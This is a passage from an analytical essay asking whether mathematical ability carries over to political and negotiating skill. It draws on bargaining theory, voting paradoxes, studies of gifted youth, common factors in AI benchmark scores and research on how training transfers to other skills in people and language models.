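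Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war on their own. He thinks a more common danger is that a declining state attacks because its growing rival cannot credibly promise restraint later. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Powell (2006) extended this work and identified large, rapid shifts in power as the common element in several such failures of commitment.

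A capable mediator could still make promises safer by dividing a withdrawal into small steps, so that neither side gains much by cheating on any one of them, or by designing inspections that reveal cheating early. An AI might read both sides' secret plans and report only the odds of victory, but each side would have to trust that the AI was neutral and that the other's files were genuine. The mediator might also have no power to punish whoever breaks the agreement.

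### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Secrets also limit peaceful bargaining. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied one seller, one buyer and one object. Each person knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the range and likelihood of the other's possible values. If the two ranges overlap, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider pays a subsidy or someone has to take part at an expected loss. The theorem assumes that both people play rationally, so it applies even to perfect negotiators.

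Suppose the buyer and the seller each value an object at some amount from $0 to $100, with every amount equally likely. Even the best procedure then produces a sale only if the buyer's value is at least $25 higher than the seller's. In one such procedure, both write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two prices. A seller who values the object at $40 does best to ask for about $52, and a buyer who values it at $60 does best to offer about $48. They miss a sale that would have made them $20 better off in total, although neither has made a mistake. About 44 percent of worthwhile sales fail this way, but these are the least valuable ones, so only about 16 percent of the possible gains are lost.

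McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that the loss need not exceed half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is lower than the buyer's median value. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that trade can be fully efficient when the value each trader places on an extra dollar can vary.

More intelligence could help find better rules for negotiation, a problem studied in mechanism design, a branch of economics. It could also help find an outsider, such as a foreign government, willing to pay part of the cost of a settlement. But it could not give two self-interested negotiators a reason to reveal the worst terms they would accept when they gain by hiding them.

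### People who want different things

In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, written shortly after the unit distance result in 2026, the mathematician and epidemiologist Adam Kucharski disputes the idea that machines that master mathematical reasoning will have mastered intelligence. He describes the Prussian Code, an 18th-century attempt to provide a law for every possible situation. The final version, which took effect in 1794, had more than 17,000 articles, but it left technical terms undefined and many cases unanswered. Judges could not rely on earlier decisions, so they had to interpret the code themselves.

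Mathematicians can begin from agreed axioms, but citizens disagree about what is fair or equal. The American Declaration of Independence called human equality self-evident. At Gettysburg in 1863, during the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln called it a proposition because he knew many people denied it. Kucharski also cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who noted in 2022 that even if developers could make AI do exactly what they wanted, people would still have to agree on what it should do.

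Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, called problems of this kind "wicked" in 1973. (Hogarth's wicked learning environments are a separate idea.) They contrasted wicked problems with tame ones, such as solving an equation, where people agree on the question and can recognise the answer. People do not agree on how to state a wicked problem. Someone who thinks poverty is a lack of jobs will propose different measures from someone who thinks it is a lack of schooling, so the choice of definition does much to determine the policy. Planners also have no test that shows when they have finished, and they cannot undo every failed attempt. For example, a city that regrets building a motorway through a neighbourhood cannot simply restore the neighbourhood.

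Some social problems are much less wicked than others. Amodei gives the example of smallpox, which an international campaign eradicated in the 1970s. Most people shared the aim, and the number of cases showed whether the campaign was working. Better planning can achieve a great deal in those conditions.

Voting may seem to be the obvious way to settle a disagreement about aims. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that it cannot always do so in a consistent way. Suppose that three parties of equal size must choose what to do about a river:

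| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Dam | Canal | Nothing |
| Blue | Canal | Nothing | Dam |
| Yellow | Nothing | Dam | Canal |

Two of the three parties prefer the dam to the canal, two prefer the canal to doing nothing, and two prefer doing nothing to the dam. Whichever option they choose, a majority would prefer a different one.

Arrow showed that changing the voting rule cannot remove every problem of this kind. If there are at least three options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet all these conditions:

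- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

There are some ways around the theorem. Majority voting gives consistent results if the options can be placed in order along a single line, as tax rates can, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. A voting rule could also take into account how strongly people feel, which rankings do not show, but people might then exaggerate.

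An AI that understood all three parties might find a fourth plan that each of them liked better than building a dam, building a canal or doing nothing. If no such plan existed, it could not work out from the rankings what the majority wanted, because the majority has no consistent preference. But it could help the chair, who sets the order of the votes, get the outcome she wants without changing what the other parties want. If she puts the dam against the canal first, the dam wins and then loses to doing nothing. If she starts with the canal against doing nothing, the canal wins and then loses to the dam.

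### How far the limits can move

Amodei thinks it is implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He argues that over time it can find ways around many of the other limits, for example by building tools to collect missing data or improving a slow approval process. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 percent a year in the late 20th century after planners made a few important decisions, such as promoting exports. Amodei thinks AI advisers could plausibly match or exceed that growth rate. But he is less confident about economic growth than about new technology, since governments may refuse the advice and corruption may keep it from working. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace, because it can help both sides in a conflict.

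Good advice also has to persuade the people in power. Alexander expects AI forecasters to keep improving but is pessimistic about their effect on policy. He notes that governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, and that well-informed people repeat false claims that an AI on their phone could correct. His main hope is that people would come to rely on AI forecasts after many years of good ones.

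Disputes that experienced human mediators have failed to settle would be a good test of how much intelligence matters. Suppose AI mediators with the same authority, money and access repeatedly found terms that both sides accepted and kept. This would be evidence that a lack of ability had limited the earlier talks, especially if similar disputes without AI mediators stayed unresolved over the same period. If the AI's proposals were better by both sides' own standards and governments still rejected them, the obstacle would more likely be distrust or domestic politics.

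## Do the mathematically strong tend to be strong elsewhere?

If one general ability contributes to both mathematics and politics, people who are exceptional at mathematics should usually be better than average at politics, and the same should be true of AI models. If careful studies found no such correlation, the case for a single general ability would be much weaker. Finding one, however, would not show that studying mathematics improves political skill.

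### Children with exceptional test scores

In 1971 psychologists founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which they planned to run for 50 years. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, it covers more than 5,000 people in five groups. Four of the groups joined at about age 12 or 13, after taking the SAT, an American college entrance test designed for students four or five years older. Very able students' scores still differ widely at 12, whereas by 17 nearly all of them score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them.

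Four decades later, *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) reported on 1,650 participants who had been in the top 1 percent for mathematical reasoning. By then, 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university, 2.3 percent were top executives at well-known companies, and 2.4 percent were attorneys at major firms or organisations. These percentages are far higher than one would expect among ordinary Americans.

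Executives and attorneys often have to persuade and bargain, so these careers are some evidence that mathematical talent goes together with social skill. The evidence is indirect, because an attorney can also succeed by drafting excellent tax documents. Some of the children may also have had richer parents and better schools than average, which would help in any career.

Lubinski and Benbow (2021) conclude in *Intellectual Precocity* that there is no level beyond which more ability stops mattering. They divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 percent, into quarters by their combined mathematics and verbal scores. Over 25 years later, people in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent or a very high income. But a combined score can't show whether mathematics in particular mattered.

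To separate the two abilities, Park (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, worked with Lubinski and Benbow on data from 2,409 participants. He gave each person a score for level, the sum of the mathematics and verbal scores, and one for tilt, the mathematics score minus the verbal score. A child with 700 in mathematics and 500 in verbal reasoning has the same level as a child with 500 and 700, but their tilts are +200 and −200. Park then looked up what the participants had achieved about 25 years after the test. Their average scores as children were:

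| Later achievement | Mathematics | Verbal |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | 626 | 471 |
| Novel or other literary publication | 561 | 567 |
| Doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 642 | 499 |
| Doctorate in the humanities | 553 | 572 |

The science and humanities groups did not differ significantly in overall ability, but they differed greatly in tilt, the balance between mathematical and verbal ability. The gap in tilt between the patent holders and the literary authors was 1.67 standard deviations. If tilt follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the average author leaned further towards verbal ability than about 95 percent of the patent holders.

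Supporters of general ability can point out that the participants who became authors had also been very good at mathematics as children. According to Lubinski and Benbow, the top 1 in 200 children of that age score 500 or above in mathematics, and the future authors averaged 561. But the study admitted only gifted children, so it does not show that authors in general are good at mathematics. Supporters of the domain-by-domain view can point to the tilts, though these may reflect preference as much as skill. A girl who is excellent at mathematics and even better with words might become a novelist because she enjoys writing, even if she could also have been a good engineer.

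Park left out the social sciences, business and management, so his results do not cover the fields closest to politics. Lubinski and Benbow list some political careers from two even more exceptional groups, 579 people in all, who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in either mathematics or verbal reasoning. One became a deputy assistant to an American president and advised on national policy. Another argued more than ten cases before the Supreme Court. But the list is a selection of the most striking careers and does not include each person's scores. Some participants with extraordinary mathematics scores had verbal scores only around the threshold for the top 1 percent.

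The study may soon provide more evidence on public life. In *Study Updates*, Benbow and Lubinski (2026) told participants from the 1970s that a new survey would begin in January 2027. Most of them will be in their sixties by then, so the survey could record nearly all the offices they will ever hold.

### How selection distorts correlations

Studying only very gifted people can hide a correlation. Suppose eight people score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 in mathematics and, in the same order, 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8 and 7 in negotiation. The correlation is 0.90 across all eight but 0.60 among the four best mathematicians, and the best mathematician scores lower in negotiation than the second best. Statisticians call this range restriction. When people in a sample are nearly equal in one ability, their differences in a second ability come mostly from other influences.

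The effect is large in a sample like Park's. If mathematics and negotiation scores followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.5 among all adults, their correlation among the top 1 percent in mathematics would be only about 0.18. A researcher who found no clear link between the two skills among mathematics professors would therefore learn little about the link among people in general. Park notes that engineering and physics professors who say SAT mathematics scores mean little are making a similar mistake, because their applicants all score near the maximum.

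Selecting people for two abilities at once can even create a negative correlation between them. Suppose a foreign ministry grades applicants on analysis and on charm, each from 1 to 5, and all 25 combinations are equally common, so the two grades are unrelated. If the ministry hires everyone whose grades add up to at least 8, the correlation among its staff will be −0.5, because an applicant with mediocre charm gets in only with excellent analysis. Someone who worked there might conclude that brilliant people tend to be tactless, although this is not true of the applicants.

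### Politicians, managers and mathematicians in office

Swedish data avoid most of this problem, because for decades nearly all young men in Sweden took the same tests for military service. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), the economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and their colleagues matched the results with records of municipal politicians and members of parliament. On average, the politicians scored higher than the population on cognitive ability and on a leadership rating that a psychologist gave after an interview. They also scored higher than other men from similar families, so a privileged background does not explain the whole difference.

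This is better evidence of a link between intelligence and politics than a list of careers, because it includes the men who never went into politics. But the cognitive test measured general reasoning, not advanced mathematics, and winning an election doesn't show that someone governs well. Voters and parties may just prefer candidates who seem clever.

Research on leaders in other settings finds a modest positive correlation between intelligence and leadership. In 2004 the psychologist Timothy Judge and his colleagues combined 151 samples and estimated the correlation at 0.21, or 0.27 after correcting for range restriction. At 0.27, intelligence would account for about 7 percent of the variance in leadership.

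Very high intelligence might even be a disadvantage. For *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017), John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton gave intelligence tests to 379 middle managers at multinational companies and asked colleagues to rate the managers' leadership. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120, higher than roughly 91 percent of people, and then fell. Simonton had predicted a peak about 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the group being led, partly because followers may find a much cleverer leader hard to understand.

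If the same holds in politics, a great mathematician could make a less popular minister than someone moderately clever. But the ratings measured how colleagues saw the managers, not what the managers achieved. A government could also keep a brilliant but hard-to-follow person as an adviser and let someone else explain the policy.

A few famous mathematicians have tried politics. Pierre-Simon Laplace lasted about six weeks as Napoleon's interior minister in 1799, and Napoleon later mocked him for bringing "the spirit of the infinitely small" into government. Cédric Villani, who won the Fields Medal in 2010, entered the French parliament in 2017, failed to become mayor of Paris in 2020 and lost his seat in 2022. Nicușor Dan, who won two gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, became mayor of Bucharest in 2020 and president of Romania in 2025.

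Such cases are weak evidence either way. People remember them because they are unusual, and nobody has counted the mathematicians who tried to enter politics and failed. The results also depended on much besides ability, as when Napoleon replaced Laplace with his own brother.

### Numeracy and political evidence

A politician or voter who is good with numbers will not necessarily read political statistics more accurately. In an experiment reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) found that skill with numbers helped people interpret data correctly on some subjects but not others.

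The researchers first tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability and willingness to reason with quantitative information. Each person then saw a small table of results from an invented study of either a new skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The numbers were always the same, but they swapped the column headings so that the cream or the ban appeared to work in one version and backfire in the other.

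In an example from *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Someone who compares only 223 with 75, or only 223 with 107, will conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75 percent of the cities with gun control and 84 percent of those without, so the data favour gun control. Kahan and his co-authors chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer.

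The more numerate people did much better when the data were about a skin cream. When the data were about a gun ban, answers split along political lines, and the split was wider among the more numerate. Numerate liberals tended to get the right answer when the data favoured the ban, and numerate conservatives when the data went against it. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively, to defend what their own side believes. If so, mathematical talent would help political judgement least on the issues where the public disagrees most.

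Later work has weakened that conclusion. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, also found that people's politics biased their answers, but did not find greater bias among more numerate people. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project site, questioned whether their study was a convincing replication.

The strongest challenge comes from *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which tested a large, nationally representative sample on five contentious issues. People were more accurate when the result suited their politics. But the more numerate were more accurate than the less numerate whether or not they liked the result. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* tested 1,114 people on topics such as masks and vaccines and found no significant difference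 between Democrats and Republicans.

Stagnaro and colleagues tested more issues on a better sample, so their result deserves more weight than the original. It supports a positive correlation between numeracy and at least one political skill, even on divisive subjects. But this skill is narrow. Working out two percentages from a table about gun control is still arithmetic, and someone who does it perfectly may not know how to get a gun law through a legislature.

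### A common factor in AI benchmarks

Researchers can look for the same kind of correlation among AI models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Many use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. If that sum captures most of the variance, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest.

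Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes early attempts to find common factors in language models' performance. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and his colleagues found three related factors among 29 models, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variance among 591 models. That year Yangjun Ruan and his colleagues analysed 77 models and found that the first component accounted for about 80 percent of the variance. They also used the components and weaker models' results to predict how stronger models would do on harder tasks.

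Newer analyses also show that the scores have a lot in common. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute reports that one component explained 90 percent of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. This is about twice the share that g explains in people's test scores, but his benchmarks covered only general knowledge, science, coding and two kinds of mathematics.

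The share is smaller across a wider range of tasks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a late 2025 analysis of data from an index that combines 39 benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI reports that the largest component captured about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and those for school competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming were similar in size.

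Epoch AI also found a weaker second component, barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at operating a computer but poor at interpreting images and at very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, so the group named the component "Claudiness". This pattern suggests that Anthropic's emphasis on coding and computer use had not automatically made its models exceptional at mathematics. All five versions date from 2024 or 2025, so the pattern may not hold for later ones.

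Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs all the tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each in turn because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would rise together in both worlds, so the general component doesn't show whether ability is general or developers build it domain by domain.

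A common factor among models also does not mean that their abilities combine as people's do. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models and 11 volunteers a game in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already ruled out. The volunteers made most of their mistakes by forgetting earlier moves, and did almost perfectly when they could see a record of them. Several models failed the harder version with images even with the full record. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues against putting people and models on a single scale, because some tasks that are trivial for people are hard for models.

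### Why models should be compared at similar scale

Much of the correlation among models could come from their size, since larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Consider six imaginary models:

| Model | Mathematics | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Small A | 20 | 34 |
| Small B | 22 | 32 |
| Small C | 24 | 30 |
| Large A | 80 | 94 |
| Large B | 82 | 92 |
| Large C | 84 | 90 |

Across all six models, the correlation between mathematics and negotiation is 0.99, because the large models beat the small ones at both tasks. But within each size group, the model that is better at mathematics is always worse at negotiation. A developer who relied on the overall correlation to choose between two large models for a negotiation would pick the worse negotiator.

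Release dates create the same problem. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that comparing models from very different years raises the figure. One of its benchmarks includes models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank those models in roughly the same order.

Researchers have tried to remove these influences with statistics. Kearns analysed 19 language and reasoning tasks, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.64. After he subtracted the score predicted from each model's number of parameters, the average fell to 0.48. Krakauer did the same with release date, and his average fell from 0.82 to 0.71. The main component in his analysis still accounted for 77 percent of the variance, down from 90.

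These results suggest that scale and time explain some, but not all, of the correlations. The remaining correlations may partly reflect other influences that neither correction removes. Models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text, and models released in the same month can differ greatly in size.

Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in his data is largely a stand-in for model size. In his simplest analysis, that factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared. When he added model size and assumed that scores rise along an S-shaped curve, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 36 percent. But he got almost the same split from the S-shaped curve alone, so the curve may explain the change better than size does.

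Krakauer argues that models have become more specialised. His main component captured 92 percent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent among four released after September 2024. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, as he acknowledges. After he removed the main component, the remaining correlations between his five benchmarks averaged −0.24. Removing a component to which five tests contribute almost equally pushes the average to about −0.25 whether or not there are trade-offs, so this result is not evidence of them.

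Among the individual pairs, competition mathematics and graduate science stayed positively correlated, at 0.59, but graduate science and simpler arithmetic problems were negatively correlated, at −0.80. Some models may be relatively better at deep reasoning and others at routine calculation, so even "good at mathematics" may describe more than one skill.

Comparing models of similar scale is a better test of whether mathematical and social skill go together, but it risks range restriction. If the leading models are all excellent at mathematics, the small differences between them may be mostly noise, which could hide a real link with negotiation. Kearns points out that companies may also release only the models that did well in their own tests, which would narrow the range further. The ideal sample would contain models of the same scale that differ widely in mathematical skill, for example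 because their developers used different training data.

### Analyses that include social tasks

None of this directly tests whether models that are strong at mathematics are also good with people, because the large analyses include hardly any social tasks. Epoch AI sorts its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". None of Krakauer's five benchmarks is social, and the closest to a social task among Kearns's 19 is a test of recognising sarcasm.

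*AGC-Bench* (2026) extends the method to creativity. It found that one factor explained 81.5 percent of the variance in 83 models' scores across six creative domains, and nearly as much after the researchers controlled for reasoning about new problems. This suggests that creativity may be partly separate from reasoning. But controlling for reasoning does not control for scale, so differences in model size and training could still explain the common factor.

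*SimBench* (2025) is the most relevant to mathematics of several smaller studies that compare social tasks directly with standard benchmarks. It measures how well a model can simulate human behaviour. Across eight models, this ability correlated at 0.94 with a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with competition mathematics. Predicting people may depend more on knowing a lot about the world than on solving hard equations. With only eight models, however, the true correlation with mathematics could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.34 and 0.89, and the one with the broad test could be as low as 0.70.

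The kind of social task also seems to matter. *SocialGym* (2026) had models play games with one another, including some in which players hide their roles and try to work out everyone else's. Success in these hidden-role games correlated at 0.75 to 0.90 with scores on tests of general reasoning and theory of mind. The correlations were weaker for games about economic choices. How well ten models kept secrets during play correlated at only 0.34 to 0.51 with general knowledge and reasoning. With ten models, researchers would normally need a correlation of about 0.63 to rule out chance.

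Bargaining shows a similar pattern. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) found that models with better benchmark scores generally got better prices in a buying and selling game, though with exceptions. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), ten models negotiated contracts, and their earnings correlated at 0.82 with their ranking for strategic reasoning. Across all six of its games, results matched that ranking much more closely than a ranking of general capability. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked fifth for strategic reasoning overall, but first in a board game and between sixth and eighth in three card games.

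*GENSTRAT* also illustrates the problem of scale. In two of the games, each of the five leading models did better than all five others. A gap like this can produce a high correlation by itself, as it does among the six imaginary models.

A rare comparison within one family of models, however, suggests that greater size does not improve every skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters did about equally well on measures of social intelligence. OpenAI's o1-preview did best in that test, and the researchers credited its lead mainly to logical and mathematical reasoning, but it still trailed people by at least 11 percent. Both findings concern models about two years old and may not hold for today's.

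Researchers can't easily pool these studies, because they test different models on different tasks. *SocialArena* (2026) describes tests of social intelligence as fragmented, because each typically covers only one or a few abilities. If mathematics and negotiation had a true correlation of 0.5 among models of similar scale, a study would need only about 29 such models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

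## Does training in mathematics improve other skills?

Correlations cannot show whether studying more mathematics would make someone a better negotiator. Researchers have to change how much mathematics someone learns and see whether their other skills change. Psychologists have studied transfer, the effect of learning one skill on others, in people for more than a century. AI researchers can study it with better control by training identical copies of a model in different ways.

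### Identical elements

Thorndike and Woodworth's theory that practice carries over only through shared elements was based on much simpler tasks than Latin or mathematics. In one experiment, people practised judging the areas of paper rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres until they had become much more accurate. Compared with their improvement on these rectangles, they improved only 44 percent as much on other shapes of the same size and only 30 percent as much on larger rectangles. If practice had strengthened a general power of judgement, they should have improved about equally on all of these. Thorndike and Woodworth thought the shared elements could be facts, procedures or habits.

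For a 1924 study, Thorndike gave more than 8,000 American high school students an intelligence test at the start and end of a school year, then compared the gains of students who had taken different subjects. The choice of subjects made very little difference. Students who scored high at the start gained the most, whatever they studied. Thorndike suggested that certain subjects seem to produce good thinkers because good thinkers choose them.

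The theory is hard to apply to a new case, because it doesn't specify how to count elements. In 2002 Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci offered a more practical way to judge how far apart two tasks are. They listed six ways in which the setting can change between training and use. For someone who practises algebra at school, they might work out like this:

| What can change | Using algebra in a physics exam | Using it in peace talks |
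|---|---|---|
| Field of knowledge | physics | politics |
| Place | the same school | a hotel abroad |
| Time since training | weeks | decades |
| Purpose | another exam | ending a war |
| Company | alone | two delegations |
| Form | written | mostly spoken |

Barnett and Ceci also asked what the person has to transfer, which could be a fixed procedure or a general principle. Carrying out a method on request is easier than realising, without a hint, that it applies. An exam question usually makes it obvious that a student should write down an equation, but a negotiator has to notice unprompted that the other side's last three offers form a pattern worth calculating.

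### Chess, music and memory training

In 2019 Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and their colleagues pooled the results of earlier meta-analyses of training, including memory exercises, video games, music and chess. Memory exercises improved scores on similar memory tasks. Gains in less related skills, such as reasoning and language, were small at best, and they fell to zero once the researchers allowed for unpublished failures and weak control groups.

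The choice of control group matters because a child who starts chess lessons also gets a new teacher, extra attention and a reason to expect improvement. If the control group gets nothing, any of these could explain a difference in later scores. An active control group gets something equally engaging, such as draughts lessons, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from chess itself.

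The result held for children, adults and older people, and Sala and his colleagues called the lack of far transfer a constant of human cognition. That is a strong conclusion to draw from programmes that mostly lasted weeks or months, none of which taught advanced mathematics.

### What advanced mathematics changes

Nina Attridge and Matthew Inglis studied mathematics itself in 2013. Students in England choose a few subjects to study from the age of 16, and Attridge and Inglis followed some who had chosen mathematics and some who had chosen English literature. At the start and end of a year, the students judged inferences from abstract "if" statements. In more familiar words, suppose that if the ceasefire holds, the border will open. Four inferences are tempting:

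- The ceasefire holds, so the border will open. (Valid)
- The border has not opened, so the ceasefire has not held. (Valid)
- The border has opened, so the ceasefire has held. (Invalid)
- The ceasefire has not held, so the border will not open. (Invalid)

The mathematics students' reasoning changed more over the year than the literature students', although nobody had taught them formal logic. They became better at rejecting the invalid inferences, but not at accepting the second valid one, which requires reasoning backwards from a false result. They seemed to be learning to treat an "if" statement as irrelevant whenever its first half is false, which is not how logicians define it.

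This is some evidence that mathematics can improve reasoning outside mathematics. But the change was narrow and involved a kind of reasoning that mathematicians use constantly, so Thorndike could have explained it by a shared element. The students also chose their own subjects, and those who chose mathematics might have developed this way anyway.

### Why schooling raises test scores

Education as a whole has much clearer benefits. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. Some of the data came from countries that had raised the school leaving age, which forced many teenagers to stay on whether or not they were good students. In those studies the gain was about 2 points a year. The benefits seemed to last into old age.

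These gains are compatible with the failure of chess and memory training. A school year provides perhaps 1,000 hours of lessons in many subjects, while a memory programme may take 20 hours. Schools also teach many things that intelligence tests use directly, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and how to work through unfamiliar questions under time limits. If a year of school adds 5 points to each of six subtests and nothing to another four, the average across all ten rises by 3 points, even though the pupil has only learned six separate things.

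Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary had found some support for this explanation in 2015. They studied about 1,000 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a set of mental tests at about 70. Among people with similar scores at 11, those with more education did better on particular tests in old age, but the researchers found no sign that education had raised g.

Far transfer may therefore be rare even though broad education is valuable. The schooling results give only limited support to the idea that learning mathematics helps with politics, because they don't separate the effect of mathematics lessons from that of other lessons, and an IQ test doesn't measure whether someone can settle a dispute.

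### An audit of more than 20 models

Language models might transfer skills better than people do, or worse. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models whose parameters anyone can download. Developers had given these models extra training to make them better at reasoning, especially in mathematics. The researchers compared each one with the model it started from, on 12 benchmarks in three groups:

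- **Mathematics:** MATH500, OlympiadBench, and the 2024 and 2025 papers of the AIME, an American competition.
- **Other reasoning:** GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming), ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (exams for health professionals).
- **Non-reasoning:** CoQA (questions about a passage), IFEval (following exact instructions), HaluEval (recognising invented facts) and MC-TACO (common sense about time).

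To measure transfer, they first calculated the relative gain on each benchmark, which is the change in score divided by the starting score. A rise from 20 to 30 is a relative gain of 50 percent. They then averaged the gains within each group and defined the transferability index as:

100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 40 means the other group gained 40 percent as much as mathematics did. A negative index means the other group's scores fell on average while mathematics improved.

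The results depended heavily on the training method. In the main comparison, all nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating example answers, had a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, ranging from −3 to −166. Huan and colleagues report a positive index for five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning. Nearly every model improved on other reasoning tasks, with either training method.

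The evidence that imitation does harm is stronger than the evidence that reinforcement learning helps. The index can become very large when the starting score is close to zero. One small model's CoQA score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 percent and its HaluEval score from 1.1 to 2.1, while its other two scores fell slightly. These changes gave it a non-reasoning index of 104.5, which could be misread as showing that everything it learned in mathematics carried over. Another model's index of 76.1 depends on a rise in CoQA from 0.2 to 0.7.

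At least one of the positive figures also looks wrong. The paper gives the reinforcement learning model General-Reasoner an index of 38.9, but the index calculated from its published benchmark scores is about −6. Of the reinforcement learning models in the audit, DAPO-Qwen-32B improved most in mathematics but got worse on all four non-reasoning tests. Its score for following instructions dropped from 83.8 to 59.8.

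### One model trained in three ways

The models in the audit differed in size, training data and much else. For a fairer comparison, Huan and colleagues trained separate copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems.

Two copies learned by imitating solutions from a larger model, and the researchers kept only solutions that reached the right answer. One copy imitated solutions that the larger model wrote with its "thinking" mode on, in which it reasons at length before answering. The other imitated solutions written with that mode off. A third copy learned by reinforcement learning. It made 16 attempts at each problem and earned a reward for each correct final answer. These were the scores:

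| Benchmark | Before training | Imitation, thinking on | Imitation, thinking off | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
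| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test. Both copies trained by imitation improved on most of the mathematics tests but got worse at programming, the health exams and all four non-reasoning tasks.

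The comparison is not perfectly even because the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, was 50 times higher for imitation. Different methods often need different rates, but imitation might have done less damage at a lower rate.

### How much of the transfer depends on two benchmarks

Huan and colleagues report a non-reasoning index of 29.3 for the reinforcement learning copy, which can be reproduced from the published scores. The copy's relative gains in mathematics were 328, 309, 45 and 21 percent, an average of 176. Its gains on the non-reasoning tasks were 182 percent for CoQA, 14 for HaluEval, 9 for MC-TACO and 1 for IFEval. These average 52 percent, about 29 percent of the average gain in mathematics. Without CoQA, the average non-reasoning gain is only 8 percent and the index falls to about 5.

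ACPBench has the same effect on the index for the other reasoning tasks. Its score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511 percent, while none of the other three tests gained more than 37 percent. Leaving out ACPBench lowers the index from about 84 to 15. For the copy that imitated solutions with thinking on, the index falls from about 86 to just below zero.

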